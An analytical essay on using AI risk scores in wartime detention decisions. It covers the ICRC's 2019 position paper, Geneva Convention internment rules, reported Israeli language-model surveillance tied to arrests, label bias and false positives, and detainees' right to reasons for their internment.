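# AI-assisted detention decisions in armed conflict: bias, opacity and human judgement

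## Detention in war and the ICRC's 2019 paper

Parties to armed conflicts detain enemy soldiers, as well as civilians and fighters without uniforms whom they regard as dangerous. The state or armed group holding these people (the detaining authority) must decide whom to keep and for how long, usually with incomplete information. A wrong decision can keep a harmless person in custody for years or return a dangerous one to the fighting. In the 2018 law review article *Predicting Enemies*, Ashley Deeks puts the number of people US forces held in Afghanistan and Iraq at 150,000 or more.

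Software might help with such decisions. American judges already consult statistical tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend when they set bail or pass sentence. A military version would use what the detaining authority knows about a detainee to produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely that person is to pose a threat if released. Such a tool is a decision-support system, which is software that gives a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations. Many of these systems rely on machine learning, in which the software derives its rules from data rather than having a programmer write them.

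The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) briefly addressed this prospect in a position paper of June 2019. The ICRC is a neutral and independent humanitarian organisation that works to protect and assist victims of armed conflict and to strengthen international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, including the treatment of detainees.

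### Legal grounds and reviews

How much a prediction could matter depends on whom the detaining authority is holding. In a war between states, captured members of the enemy's forces become prisoners of war, and the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 lets the captor hold them on the basis of that status alone until active hostilities end. The law presumes that holding them is necessary, as Teferra (2016) explains in *National security and the right to liberty in armed conflict*, so the state does not have to prove it and no court has to review it. A risk score would add very little, because the detention does not depend on whether a particular prisoner would fight again if released.

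Internment is detention without criminal charge because the authority believes a person poses a security threat. The Fourth Geneva Convention permits the internment of civilians on grounds that depend on where they are. Under Article 42, a state may intern foreign civilians in its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Under Article 78, an occupying power may intern civilians in occupied territory if it considers this necessary "for imperative reasons of security". Teferra reads the second ground as narrower in an important respect, because the occupier may act to protect its forces and administration but may not invoke its national security at large. *GC IV*, a post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, treats internment as an exceptional measure in both settings. The decision must also concern the individual. In *Outsourcing humanity* (2025), Hackett and Comninos,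 both writing as ICRC staff, call this the most important condition that any AI tool for internment would have to respect.

A state that interns someone must review the decision. In the state's own territory, Article 43 entitles the internee to have a court or administrative board reconsider it as soon as possible. If the internment continues, the same body must review the case at least twice a year, with a view to changing the decision in the internee's favour where circumstances allow. The wording for occupied territory, in Article 78, is slightly looser. It provides for an appeal and then for periodic review, "if possible every six months", by a competent body that the occupier sets up.

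Treaty law has far fewer rules for non-international armed conflicts, in which at least one side is a non-state armed group. The main texts are Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol II of 1977. According to Deeks, they offer little guidance on whom a state may detain and do not require periodic review.

Lawyers disagree about whether these texts authorise detention at all. Some infer an authority to intern from the Protocol's mention of interned people. Teferra rejects this inference, arguing that rules on the treatment of detainees do not authorise detention, just as rules on warfare do not authorise war. But Teferra concludes from a wider reading of IHL and human rights law that security detention is permissible in these conflicts, subject to safeguards against arbitrariness. Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, accepts the inference.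 In the Lieber Institute's 2025 post *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, she argues that a court or administrative board must review civilian internment in non-international conflicts too.

In 2004, a Pentagon order created review boards at Guantanamo Bay to assess whether each detainee remained a threat to the United States and its allies. US forces had comparable procedures in Iraq and Afghanistan. The later policy for Afghanistan linked internment to the need to mitigate the threat a detainee posed and directed officials to consider his potential for rehabilitation and return to society. Tess Bridgeman (2019), a former deputy legal adviser to the US National Security Council, points out that the United States treated these processes as discretionary rather than required by IHL.

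A government that regards its review boards as a matter of policy may feel free to redesign them around a scoring tool. Some law would still bind it. Teferra describes a growing consensus that customary IHL, the unwritten rules that arise from state practice, forbids arbitrary detention in any conflict. But the detailed tests and timetables of the Fourth Convention would not be available as a standard for judging the new procedure.

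### Where a risk score could enter

The decision to intern is the earliest point at which an algorithm could be used. Troops often capture someone and hold him briefly, and the authority then has to choose between longer detention and release. Deeks considers this the most obvious place for an algorithm and compares it to a judge's decision on bail. Pejic describes the likely inputs as past activity, associations, background, social media and intelligence reports.

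An algorithm could also be used in periodic review, which resembles civilian parole. The review board would receive an updated score with the detainee's file and consider whether the reasons for internment still held. In non-international conflicts, the board may want to know how committed the detainee is to his armed group, and whether his family and friends would urge him to keep fighting or to stop. Deeks expects that programmers would struggle to quantify these factors.

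A score can also count in favour of release. Deeks (2019), in *Detaining by algorithm*, raises the possibility of a default rule under which the military would free anyone with a low score unless an official made a compelling case against release. Three scholars at the US Naval War College, James Kraska, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, made a similar suggestion in the ICRC's introduction to a 2019 series of blog posts. Their example is Iraq in 2007, when coalition forces were processing more than 26,000 detainees. They argue that if software could quickly identify the people whom the coalition had no valid reason to hold, officers could spend their time on the harder cases. This is probably the most attractive use of such a tool, since a correct recommendation would end an unjustified detention sooner, but it still depends on the software being right about who is harmless.

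Even an accurate score would answer only part of the legal question. It estimates how likely a threat is, but Articles 42 and 78 require internment to be necessary. Necessity also depends on how serious the threat would be and whether a milder measure would contain it. The Fourth Convention allows one such measure, assigned residence, which is an order to live in a particular place. Two people with the same score could therefore require different decisions. The articles also do not set a probability above which internment becomes lawful. Someone would have to choose that cut-off on legal and policy grounds, because data cannot determine it.

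### The 2019 paper

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a twelve-page paper dated 6 June 2019, sets out the organisation's institutional position. The treaty rules it cites bind the states that have accepted them, but states may decline recommendations that go beyond those rules. The ICRC does not oppose new military technology as such, but its minimum demand is that parties to a conflict be able to use any new technology in compliance with existing IHL, and that they actually do so.

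The paper has six sections. The first two are an introduction and a statement of the ICRC's general approach. The third covers what parties to conflicts might do with AI in robotic systems (including weapons), cyber and information warfare, and decision-making. The fourth covers humanitarian work, such as the use of facial recognition to find missing people. The fifth sets out the "human-centred approach" of the subtitle, with one part on human control and judgement and another on technical limits, including bias and outputs that nobody can explain. The sixth contains conclusions and recommendations.

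The paper grew out of a workshop on AI and the law of armed conflict, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 and 4 December 2018. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Legal tech experts look at impact of artificial intelligence on international law*, the hosts were a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, the college's Stockton Center and the ICRC's delegation for the United States and Canada. Participants disagreed about using AI in detention. The Naval War College scholars left the workshop seeing a use for it in processing detainees, while Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah, wrote that he was "more than a little perturbed" by the thought of moving criminal-justice tools into a war zone.

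In the spring of 2019, the ICRC published a series of posts by participants and other specialists on its law and policy blog. The posts carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the ICRC's position, so only the June paper can count as the organisation's own view. But the paper's sources on detention come mostly from the same group of specialists. It cites Deeks's article, Bridgeman's post, and another post in the series, by Lorna McGregor, as well as a report on algorithms in civilian life by the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. Deeks and Bridgeman were both writing about what militaries might do, and neither had a working military system to examine, so the paper's remarks on detention are best read as a warning by analogy.

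The ICRC's comments on detention in the paper are short. In section 3.3 it lists decisions about "who to detain and for how long" among the possible uses of decision-support systems. It adds that using these systems for detention "may also raise legal and ethical questions" and notes the parallel with risk-assessment tools in policing and the courts. In section 5.1 it names decisions on the use of force as the most significant, then includes detention among the decisions that "could also have serious consequences". Later in that section it predicts that AI in detention "will likely require careful consideration" of the human control needed. In section 6 it suggests that the approach it developed for autonomous weapons "would also be pertinent" to decision support for targeting and detention.

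The ICRC's language on the use of force is much firmer than its language on detention. Human control over AI as a means of warfare "is required" for compliance with the law. Combatants have a duty to make the judgements that the rules on attacks require, and the ICRC states that they cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine. It calls for internationally agreed limits on autonomy in weapon systems but proposes nothing comparable for detention.

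The ICRC's general principle is that human judgement is essential in decisions with serious consequences for people's lives, especially where specific rules of IHL govern them. The paper describes detention decisions as having such consequences and falling under such rules. Its tentative phrasing on detention therefore leaves open how much human control is needed and what form it should take, but does not suggest that a machine may make the decision.

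The ICRC also grants that these systems "may enable better decisions by humans in conducting hostilities", because they can collect and analyse available information faster and more widely. But it warns that the same analyses might also lead to worse decisions and to violations of the law. Both points concern the conduct of hostilities, and the ICRC does not repeat the concession when it discusses detention. Deeks makes a similar case for detention, and thinks that careful use of algorithms could avoid some human biases, help officials comply with legal standards and bring more of a government's data to bear on each case.

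An edited version of the paper, the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, appeared online on 18 March 2021. The passages on detention are almost unchanged, but the ICRC now warns that "over-reliance" on algorithmic analyses could lead to worse decisions, which puts more emphasis on the people using them. It went further on weapons, urging "great caution" over AI in weapon systems and stating that limits on autonomous weapons are needed. The ICRC's position on the use of force was already firmer than its position on detention, and the gap had, if anything, widened.

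### The record of actual use

Biometric identification is the one AI-related practice in military detention with a substantial public record. Pejic reports that coalition forces in Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial photographs from almost nine million people. A US military programme in Iraq enrolled roughly two million. The forces in Afghanistan checked detainees against watchlists and looked for links to evidence of insurgent activity, and commanders used the results when deciding whom to hold or release.

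A biometric match identifies a person and shows whether a file on him exists. It is not a risk score, because it does not estimate what he will do next, but a wrong watchlist entry could harm a detainee just as much. The data can also outlast the authority that gathered it. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they gained control of the US-built databases and devices. Reports soon described fighters using them to identify and detain, or execute, former security personnel and opponents.

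There is almost no public record of AI being used for prediction in military detention. Pejic found no publicly confirmed case of a "fully algorithmic-driven" detention decision. That finding does not cover scores that merely influenced an officer or a review board, but she also found hardly any public trace of other AI tools in military detention. Deeks had reported in 2018 that she knew of no evidence that the US military was studying the criminal-justice tools, though she allowed then, and again in 2019, that comparable systems might already exist in secret. Because military detention is closed to most outsiders, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses such tools.

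The closest thing to a reported case comes from the West Bank. In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet published a joint investigation. +972's English version, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, describes a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, that the Israeli military intelligence unit Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Palestinian conversations.

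Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's lead, told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that his team had tried to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held. Ori Goshen, co-head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. He also said that language models could help intelligence agencies draw up lists of suspects for arrest, but he was describing potential benefits, not what this model did.

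The rest comes from anonymous sources. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one put its training data at 100 billion words. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had used it.

The claims about arrests concern smaller language models that the sources said the army was already using. Two sources said these models searched surveillance material for Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One described a model that picked out words suggesting "troublemaking", and said the army had also tried to predict who might throw stones during raids. Intelligence sources told the reporters that such tools, together with mass surveillance, had made arrests significantly more frequent. Several added that a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative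 detention, in which a person is held for six months without charge or trial on evidence they do not see. The six months can be extended.

The Israeli military did not answer the reporters' specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information. It said that whenever it uses technological tools, professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure that intelligence is as accurate as possible. It separately told The Jerusalem Post that it uses a variety of intelligence methods against terrorist activity and could not detail how it processes information. In neither reply did the military confirm or deny that language models contribute to arrests. The Post's article otherwise relays the same investigation without independently corroborating it.

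Even by the sources' account, commanders still chose whom to arrest from lists that software had helped to fill, so algorithms did not make the detention decisions themselves. The sources thought the most pressing issue in the West Bank was the number of arrests that the tools made possible, followed by the tools' accuracy. A vague suspicion would fall well short of "imperative reasons of security", whether an analyst or a language model had raised it.

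Public debate in 2026 has continued to focus on the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations discussions in June, opens with decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel, who had contributed to the March 2025 investigation, writes about the rapid generation of bombing targets. According to Pejic, detention gets less attention because military planners tend to treat it as an afterthought and technology companies can earn far more from weapons. She is not sure that this neglect is bad, since it may give states time to work out whether AI should have any part in detention before they buy the tools.

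## Bias, scarce data and wrongful detention

In section 5.2 of its 2019 paper, the ICRC lists bias among the technical limits of machine learning. A system may reinforce prejudices people already hold, or its design and use may introduce new ones. One common source is the training data, the past cases from which a model derives its rules. If those cases are too few, inaccurate or unlike the cases the model is later used on, its predictions will be systematically wrong. The ICRC expects this to be a significant problem in armed conflict, where "high-quality, representative data for specific tasks is scarce". It adds that bias can come from how a system weights different pieces of data or interacts with its surroundings during a task.

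This account covers military AI in general, and the ICRC does not apply it to detention in detail. Following a detainee risk model from the first records to the final score makes the difficulties clearer.

### How a detainee risk model is built

Developers train a model on records of past detainees. They label each person "threat" or "no threat" and choose which recorded characteristics, called features, the model will use, such as age, place of capture or known associates. During training, software searches for the combination of features that best separates the two labels. The detaining authority can then enter a new detainee's features and receive a score, which a threshold converts into a category such as "high risk". Each step relies on the one before it, so an error in the records can affect the final category.

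At the start of a war, a military has little data about the people it is fighting. Deeks expects it to learn more about tribal relations, loyalties and travel routes as it detains more people, but the data may still be poor. She cites a team in Iraq that tried to use data to stop roadside bombs. The soldiers who gathered the data gave the task a low priority because they were trying to survive the attacks. Bombs that exploded also left less information than bombs that failed, so the US government knew more about the less effective weapons. Deeks writes in her 2019 post that officers told her military data was scattered across many systems. Bridgeman points out that some communities are wary of giving information to the authorities even in peacetime, and that people on the other side of a war will be far more reluctant.

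The labels are a bigger problem. To convict someone of a crime, the state must produce significant evidence at trial, and in the United States even an arrest requires probable cause. Deeks warns that nobody is likely to test a military's "threat" labels as rigorously. Detentions in Iraq suggest how unreliable such labels can be. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2004 that US forces had taken more than 12,000 Iraqis into custody since May 2003. It also cited an ICRC report in which unnamed military intelligence officers estimated that 70 to 90 percent of those in custody there in 2003 had been arrested by mistake. Their estimate was not an audit, but even if the true share was half their lower figure, a developer who labelled every detainee a threat would have mislabelled more than a third of them.

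People's conduct after release would make a better label, but it exists only for those whom the authority let go. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it with two probabilities. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a person with features X will turn out to be a threat, but the data yield only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that an official decided on release. These can differ widely. For example, officers may keep some men in custody because of an informant's warning that never reaches the database. If the men they release have the same recorded features but are less dangerous, a model trained on them would underestimate the risk posed by the men in custody.

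There are several ways to fill the gap, and the choice matters a great deal. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania to predict which defendants would fail to appear for trial. Defendants in jail almost always appear, because guards bring them, so their records reveal nothing about what they would have done if free. The researchers compared five treatments of these cases:

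- keep the recorded label, as if the defendant had appeared voluntarily;
- assume that every jailed defendant would have absconded;
- leave the jailed defendants out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants whose cases resemble theirs;
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants.

They trained three types of model with each treatment and found that the choice of treatment changed the predictions more than the type of model did. Every treatment rests on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. The second treatment also risks a self-fulfilling loop. It takes past detention as proof of danger, as a military would if it labelled people as threats because an earlier review board had refused to release them, and so teaches the next model to recommend more detention.

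War makes even the outcomes of released people uncertain. The detaining authority may have no record of what a person did after release, whether he went home peacefully, fled abroad or rejoined his unit under another name.

Choosing features requires local knowledge. Deeks gives the example of carrying a weapon, which reveals less about a man in Afghanistan or Yemen than an American programmer might assume, because so many men there carry one. Features can also lose their meaning during a conflict. Between 2004 and 2008, the United States fought both al Qaeda and Shiite militias in Iraq, and Deeks thinks the military would have had to consider separate algorithms for them. Bridgeman adds that when alliances shift, an old indicator may point to the wrong people.

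Opponents can deliberately make a detention model's errors worse. The ICRC warns that parties to a conflict will try to deceive each other's systems, and mentions researchers who made an image classifier mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Deceiving a model that assesses detainees would be simpler. If an armed group noticed that its members were being held for using a certain road or telephone network, it could stop using it, and the model would still give high scores to civilians who did.

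Developers normally test a model on records they held back from training. As Bridgeman explains, the result carries over to new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. The test also cannot expose a labelling error repeated throughout the archive, because the held-back records contain it too.

The last step is to set the threshold. A low one catches more real threats but also flags more harmless people. Researchers often compare tools with a measure called AUC, which doesn't require a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal-justice tools, cites values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six American pretrial instruments.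 These tools predict better than guessing, but they make many mistakes even with civilian records.

### The portability trap

A military short of data might borrow a model from a civilian court or an earlier war. Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors call it a portability trap to assume wrongly that a model built for one social setting will work in another. Deeks applies the idea to detention. American bail and parole tools use facts such as age, marital status and employment, and their designers understand the society those facts come from. A job or a previous arrest may mean something quite different in an occupied town.

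Deeks's 2018 article describes a military accident that involved the same error in simpler software. The US military programmed its Patriot missiles to fire on any target in the upper atmosphere, where it was reasonable to treat everything as hostile. It later used the same program at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew, and shot two of them down. The program worked as intended, but its designers' assumption that every target was hostile did not hold at lower altitudes.

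Hackett and Comninos add that borrowed tools can also create legal problems. A tool designed for a high-security prison, or for a system governed by human rights law, may carry assumptions that conflict with the rules on wartime detention. Prisoners of war, for example, are not serving a punishment, and the Third Geneva Convention generally gives them freedom of movement inside their camp. Software built to keep convicts in close confinement would therefore apply the wrong rules even if its predictions were accurate. Hackett and Comninos also caution against moving a threat-assessment model from one population to another without careful adaptation, and call for a new legal review whenever an existing tool gets a new purpose or setting. Such a review would, in principle, catch some mismatches, but adapting the model would still require reliable local data, and borrowing was attractive because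 that data was lacking.

### Rare threats and false positives

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, an authority holds 10,000 detainees, 500 of whom are real threats. Its tool flags 80% of the threats and clears 80% of the harmless people. The second column shows the results if the tool clears 95% of the harmless people instead.

| | Clears 80% of harmless people | Clears 95% of harmless people |
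|---|---:|---:|
| Real threats flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless people flagged (false positives) | 1,900 | 475 |
| Real threats cleared (false negatives) | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless people cleared | 7,600 | 9,025 |
| Share of flagged people who are threats | 17% | 46% |
| Share of cleared people who are threats | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Few of the people flagged are real threats because harmless detainees outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. A small error rate among the harmless therefore produces more flags than a high success rate among the dangerous. The example also assumes a generous level of accuracy. A tool that performed as well as the hypothetical one would ordinarily have an AUC of at least 0.80, above the range for the pretrial instruments.

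An overall accuracy figure would hide the problem. The first version of the tool classifies 80% of detainees correctly, but a rule that declared everyone harmless would classify 95% correctly while missing every threat.

The law allows internment only where security makes it necessary, and a flag that is wrong about five people in six cannot establish that. Even in the second column, a flagged person is more likely to be harmless than dangerous. A review board that relied on the flag alone would intern 475 harmless people along with 400 dangerous ones. Bridgeman writes cautiously that too much deference to an inaccurate model "could be seen as inconsistent" with a state's legal obligations. The arithmetic supports a firmer conclusion for a tool like this one. Its flag could be a reason to examine a file more closely, but the board would need other evidence to justify internment.

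The tool works better as an aid to release. About one in a hundred detainees with low scores is a threat, compared with one in twenty among all detainees. If the authority released everyone with a low score, it would still free 100 dangerous people, and it would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

All these shares depend on how many detainees are real threats, which nobody would know in practice. If the officers' estimates for Iraq meant that 10% to 30% of detainees were real threats, then 31% to 63% of the people flagged by the first version of the tool would be threats. Even at the upper end, more than a third of those flagged would be harmless. Reading the estimates this way is rough, because a person arrested by mistake might still be dangerous and one arrested for good reason might not be.

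### When the records themselves are biased

The first example assumed that the tool had learned from correct labels, but this second invented example does not. Two villages each have 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 50 (5%) are real threats. In the first village, the labels are correct. In the second, feuds and rewards for informers have led to false denunciations, and 10% of the harmless people are labelled as threats. That adds 95 false labels to the 50 true ones, so the records show 145 threats and the model learns a threat rate of 14.5%.

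Someone from the second village would tend to receive a higher score than an otherwise identical person from the first. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the model would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. A test on records held back from training would appear to confirm the difference. Removing ethnicity or religion from the features might not help either, if village, family name or travel route correlated closely with them.

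Deeks describes a similar effect in American policing. If police arrest Black men more often than other men who behave in the same way, a model trained on arrests will overestimate the risk that Black men pose. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, extend the point to labelling terrorist suspects, where a developer might treat devout Muslims as extremists. They also describe how a system that repeatedly flags people from one neighbourhood can reinforce its own error. In the invented village, high scores would lead to more detentions, and those detentions would add "threat" labels to the next set of training data.

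Bode and Bhila write about the use of force, but the IHL rule they cite also covers detainees. It forbids adverse distinction, meaning unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race, religion or national origin, and they argue that a bias can be unlawful even if unintended. If most people in the second village belonged to one religious group, a detaining authority that relied on the scores could discriminate against that group without having recorded anyone's religion.

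### Whether a usable model is possible

Deeks knows most of these problems and still thinks militaries should cautiously explore such tools, because human decisions are biased too. She argues that even a judge who claims to consider only the person in front of him probably draws on memories of similar defendants. A model would at least apply the same weights to every file. She suggests that if US forces had collected detailed and accurate information on the tens of thousands of people they held and released in Iraq between 2003 and 2009, algorithms based on it might have improved decisions about whom to release. She also expects detention algorithms to work particularly well for Israel, which she thinks has extensive information about almost everyone it captures.

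Bridgeman replies that the first question is whether anyone can build a usable model in the middle of a war. Developers would need a sizeable group of past detainees, reliable knowledge of which detentions had been correct, and characteristics that also held for people outside that group. Collecting and checking this information takes time and expert staff, while the conflict keeps changing. She does not rule such tools out, but she wants their supporters to show that a model would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than existing procedures. She suspects the technology may be "in search of a solvable problem".

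Their disagreement depends largely on whether the information is detailed and accurate, as Deeks requires. The officers' estimates suggest that early arrest records from Iraq were not. A long occupation could produce better data, especially if the authority kept track of people after release, so Bridgeman's objection is strongest in the first months of a conflict. But a large surveillance archive does not by itself solve the problem of labels, because it may hold every call a man has made without showing whether he was dangerous.

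The best-known evidence supporting Deeks comes from civilian courts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors studied bail in New York City. According to Deeks, they trained an algorithm on more than 500,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 and tested it on another 200,000. New York suited the study because the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Cases went to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter ones would have behaved. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

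In the simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mainly meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could have made these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. This is good evidence that human decisions can be improved. But the result comes from a simulation that had clean records, one narrow legal question and an outcome that courts routinely record. A wartime authority would have none of these three things.

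Later research has been less favourable to the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 re-analysis of the New York data by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such errors improved outcomes, but whether it was better to replace all their decisions depended on how one weighed jailing against crime. In a 2025 study, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk tool, and found that the tool's recommendations produced more false positives than the judges did on their own. The first randomised field trial of that tool, with 1,891 cases, found no significant difference in error rates between judges who saw its scores and judges who did not. Almost all this research is American, and most of the tools are simple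 statistical formulas, so it does not show what a modern machine-learning system could do. But it gives a military little reason to assume that a risk score will improve its decisions.

### Shadow testing

Hackett and Comninos propose shadow tests, which try out a tool without exposing detainees to its mistakes. The software runs on real cases during an operation, but nobody who decides those cases sees its output. Experts later compare the scores with what happened, and the authority can then adjust, adopt or discard the tool. Hackett and Comninos regard these tests as a necessary supplement to military exercises, which cannot reproduce every situation or the behaviour of a determined enemy.

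A shadow test could show how often essential data were missing, whether scores jumped when the fighting moved, and whether people from one village scored higher than similar people from another. It could also expose some errors. If the tool flagged a man whom the board released, and he lived peacefully afterwards, the flag was probably a false positive. If the tool cleared a man who was released and then joined an attack, it missed a threat.

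The test cannot show what people who stayed in detention would have done if released. Suppose the tool gives a detainee a low risk score and the board keeps him anyway. His conduct in custody will not show whether the board is wrongly holding a harmless man or the tool has misjudged a dangerous one. These are the cases in which a tool could end a wrongful detention, so the test provides no evidence for or against the strongest argument for using one.

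Differences between review boards could help estimate what detainees would have done if released, as differences between judges did in New York. If the authority assigned cases to boards at random and tracked the people they released, the conduct of those released by lenient boards would give some idea of how detainees held by stricter ones might have behaved. There would still be no outcomes for anyone every board would have detained.

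## Opacity and the detainee's right to challenge

No test will catch every error in a detention tool, so detainees need a chance to point out its mistakes. A detainee may know that the telephone number in his file belongs to a cousin, or that he was in hospital on the day of an attack, but he can correct the file only if someone tells him what is in it.

Section 5.2 of the 2019 paper explains why machine learning could make this difficult. Because the software derives its own rules, even its developer may struggle to tell what it has learned. The ICRC calls many of these systems black boxes because their users cannot see how an input leads to an output. It wrote that in many cases it was "currently impossible" to understand how and why a system reached its output. The same system may also respond differently to the same situation, and this problem gets worse if it keeps learning after deployment.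 A detainee's risk score could then rise between two reviews even though nothing about him had changed.

In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC again warns that complex systems can make it difficult or impossible for users to understand an output.

### Complexity, trade secrets and classification

The ICRC's account concerns opacity caused by complexity, but a score can also be opaque because a company will not disclose how its product works or because a military has classified the information behind it.

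Deeks illustrates complexity with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and invented sequences of moves that baffled human players, although nobody was hiding the reasons for them. She also cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who wrote that the administrators of "no fly" lists could not understand the logic and facts behind their own program's inferences.

In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the best-known dispute over trade secrecy, a judge imposed a long sentence partly because COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated the defendant high risk. The company treated the software as proprietary, so the defendant could not examine its accuracy. He lost his challenge, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. COMPAS does not use machine learning, as Deeks notes, so an ordinary statistical tool can be as opaque as a machine-learning one to the person it scores.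 In Fresno, California, the maker of a program that colour-coded people by threat level would not explain its "red" ratings even to the police officers who used it.

Classifying information as secret can hide the existence of a decision as well as the reasons for it. The US government has refused to tell some people why, or even whether, they were on a no-fly list. In a war, disclosing the data behind an algorithm's score might expose an informant or reveal which telephones the military was tapping. Deeks expects that a detainee may not know that an algorithm played any part in his case.

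Each of these obstacles needs its own remedy. A military can choose a simpler model, write disclosure duties into its contract with the vendor, or declassify a summary of its intelligence. Publishing the source code would not help much, because most people cannot read it and a machine-learning system's rules come from its training data. Deeks warns that even where programmers write the rules themselves, outsiders will struggle to spot the programmers' legal and value judgements.

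### The argument from reasons

Hackett and Comninos conclude that a tool which cannot give internees meaningful information about the reasons for their detention is "unlikely to be IHL compliant". The argument runs as follows:

1. The detaining authority must tell an internee why it is holding him.
2. The internee must be able to contest the decision before a review body, meaning a court or board.
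3. He can contest it only if the reasons are specific enough to answer.
4. A bare score does not supply such reasons.

Article 75(3) of Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires the detaining authority to tell internees the reasons for their internment promptly and in a language they understand. The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. Deeks points out that the Fourth Geneva Convention does not expressly oblige a state to share threat information with internees. A state outside the Protocol might therefore deny that it has a duty to give reasons.

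The Convention's review procedure is itself a good argument for giving detainees reasons. According to the EJIL: Talk! post, the purpose of review is to establish whether the reasons for internment still exist. A board can hardly do that if nobody has stated the reasons, and a right of appeal is of little use to a detainee who does not know them. Hackett and Comninos also cite a 2005 article by Pejic, who suggested that giving reasons may be part of humane treatment, since uncertainty about them causes detainees acute psychological stress. This argument is especially useful in non-international conflicts, where the duty of humane treatment applies but Article 75(3) does not.

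Articles 43 and 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention secure the right to contest detention, but only for civilian internees in wars between states. IHL treaties do not guarantee such review in non-international conflicts. Human rights law might fill the gap, though some states do not accept that human rights treaties bind them abroad. Kannegieter, in *Algorithmic Detention and International Human Rights Law*, cites the right of anyone deprived of liberty to "take proceedings before a court", and argues that treating an algorithm as the judge would depart significantly from the word's traditional meaning.

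The third premise is an interpretation, because Article 75(3) does not specify how detailed the reasons must be. Pejic's 2005 standard requires reasons that allow the detainee to take immediate steps to challenge the lawfulness of his internment. A much looser standard would defeat the purpose of giving reasons, because an authority could give every internee the same notice citing "reasons of security" and claim to have complied.

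Whether a score can supply reasons depends partly on the software. "You scored 0.83" gives a detainee nothing to dispute. A better tool might add that his known associates and place of capture raised the score most, but he still would not know which associate the authority had in mind or what the two of them had supposedly done. He could use a witness to answer a specific allegation, such as "You carried a message for this commander on 3 May." A language model could write a fluent justification for any score, but it would help him only if it named facts of this kind and the authority actually relied on them. The fourth premise therefore holds for bare scores and many explanations of scores, though probably not for every possible tool, so "unlikely" seems about right.

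The law requires reasons for a detention, which are facts about the detainee and the threat he poses. Defenders of such tools could object that human judgement is opaque too, but a board doesn't need to inspect an intelligence officer's brain to ask him which facts he relied on and where he got them. If he can only say that the software produced a high number, he has not given a reason for the detention.

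### Two hard cases

Suppose a tool flags a shopkeeper, and analysts then examine his accounts and find that he has been buying detonators for an armed group. The authority tells him about the purchases, and the board hears his reply. The argument does not rule out this use of the tool, because he knows the authority's reasons and can contest all of them, even though the software is opaque.

Much depends on whether the board stops relying on the score once it has other evidence. Deeks recommends treating a prediction as one data point, possibly an important one, in a broader intelligence analysis. The score might then still decide the case when the other evidence is weak. A board could guard against this by asking whether it would intern the man if it had never seen the score. If it would not, the score is one of the reasons for his internment, and he is entitled to an account of it that he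 can challenge. This check would not address bias in the choice of whom to investigate. The shopkeeper cannot find out why the analysts looked at his accounts and not his neighbour's, so a tool that mostly flagged members of one religious group could escape challenge in every individual case.

The other hard case involves no machine learning. An authority interns anyone with five points. It gives a detainee three points for telephone contact with a known fighter and two for being near a weapons store when troops captured him. The calculation is simple, but the authority has classified the telephone records and the location of the store, so it tells him only that he scored five.

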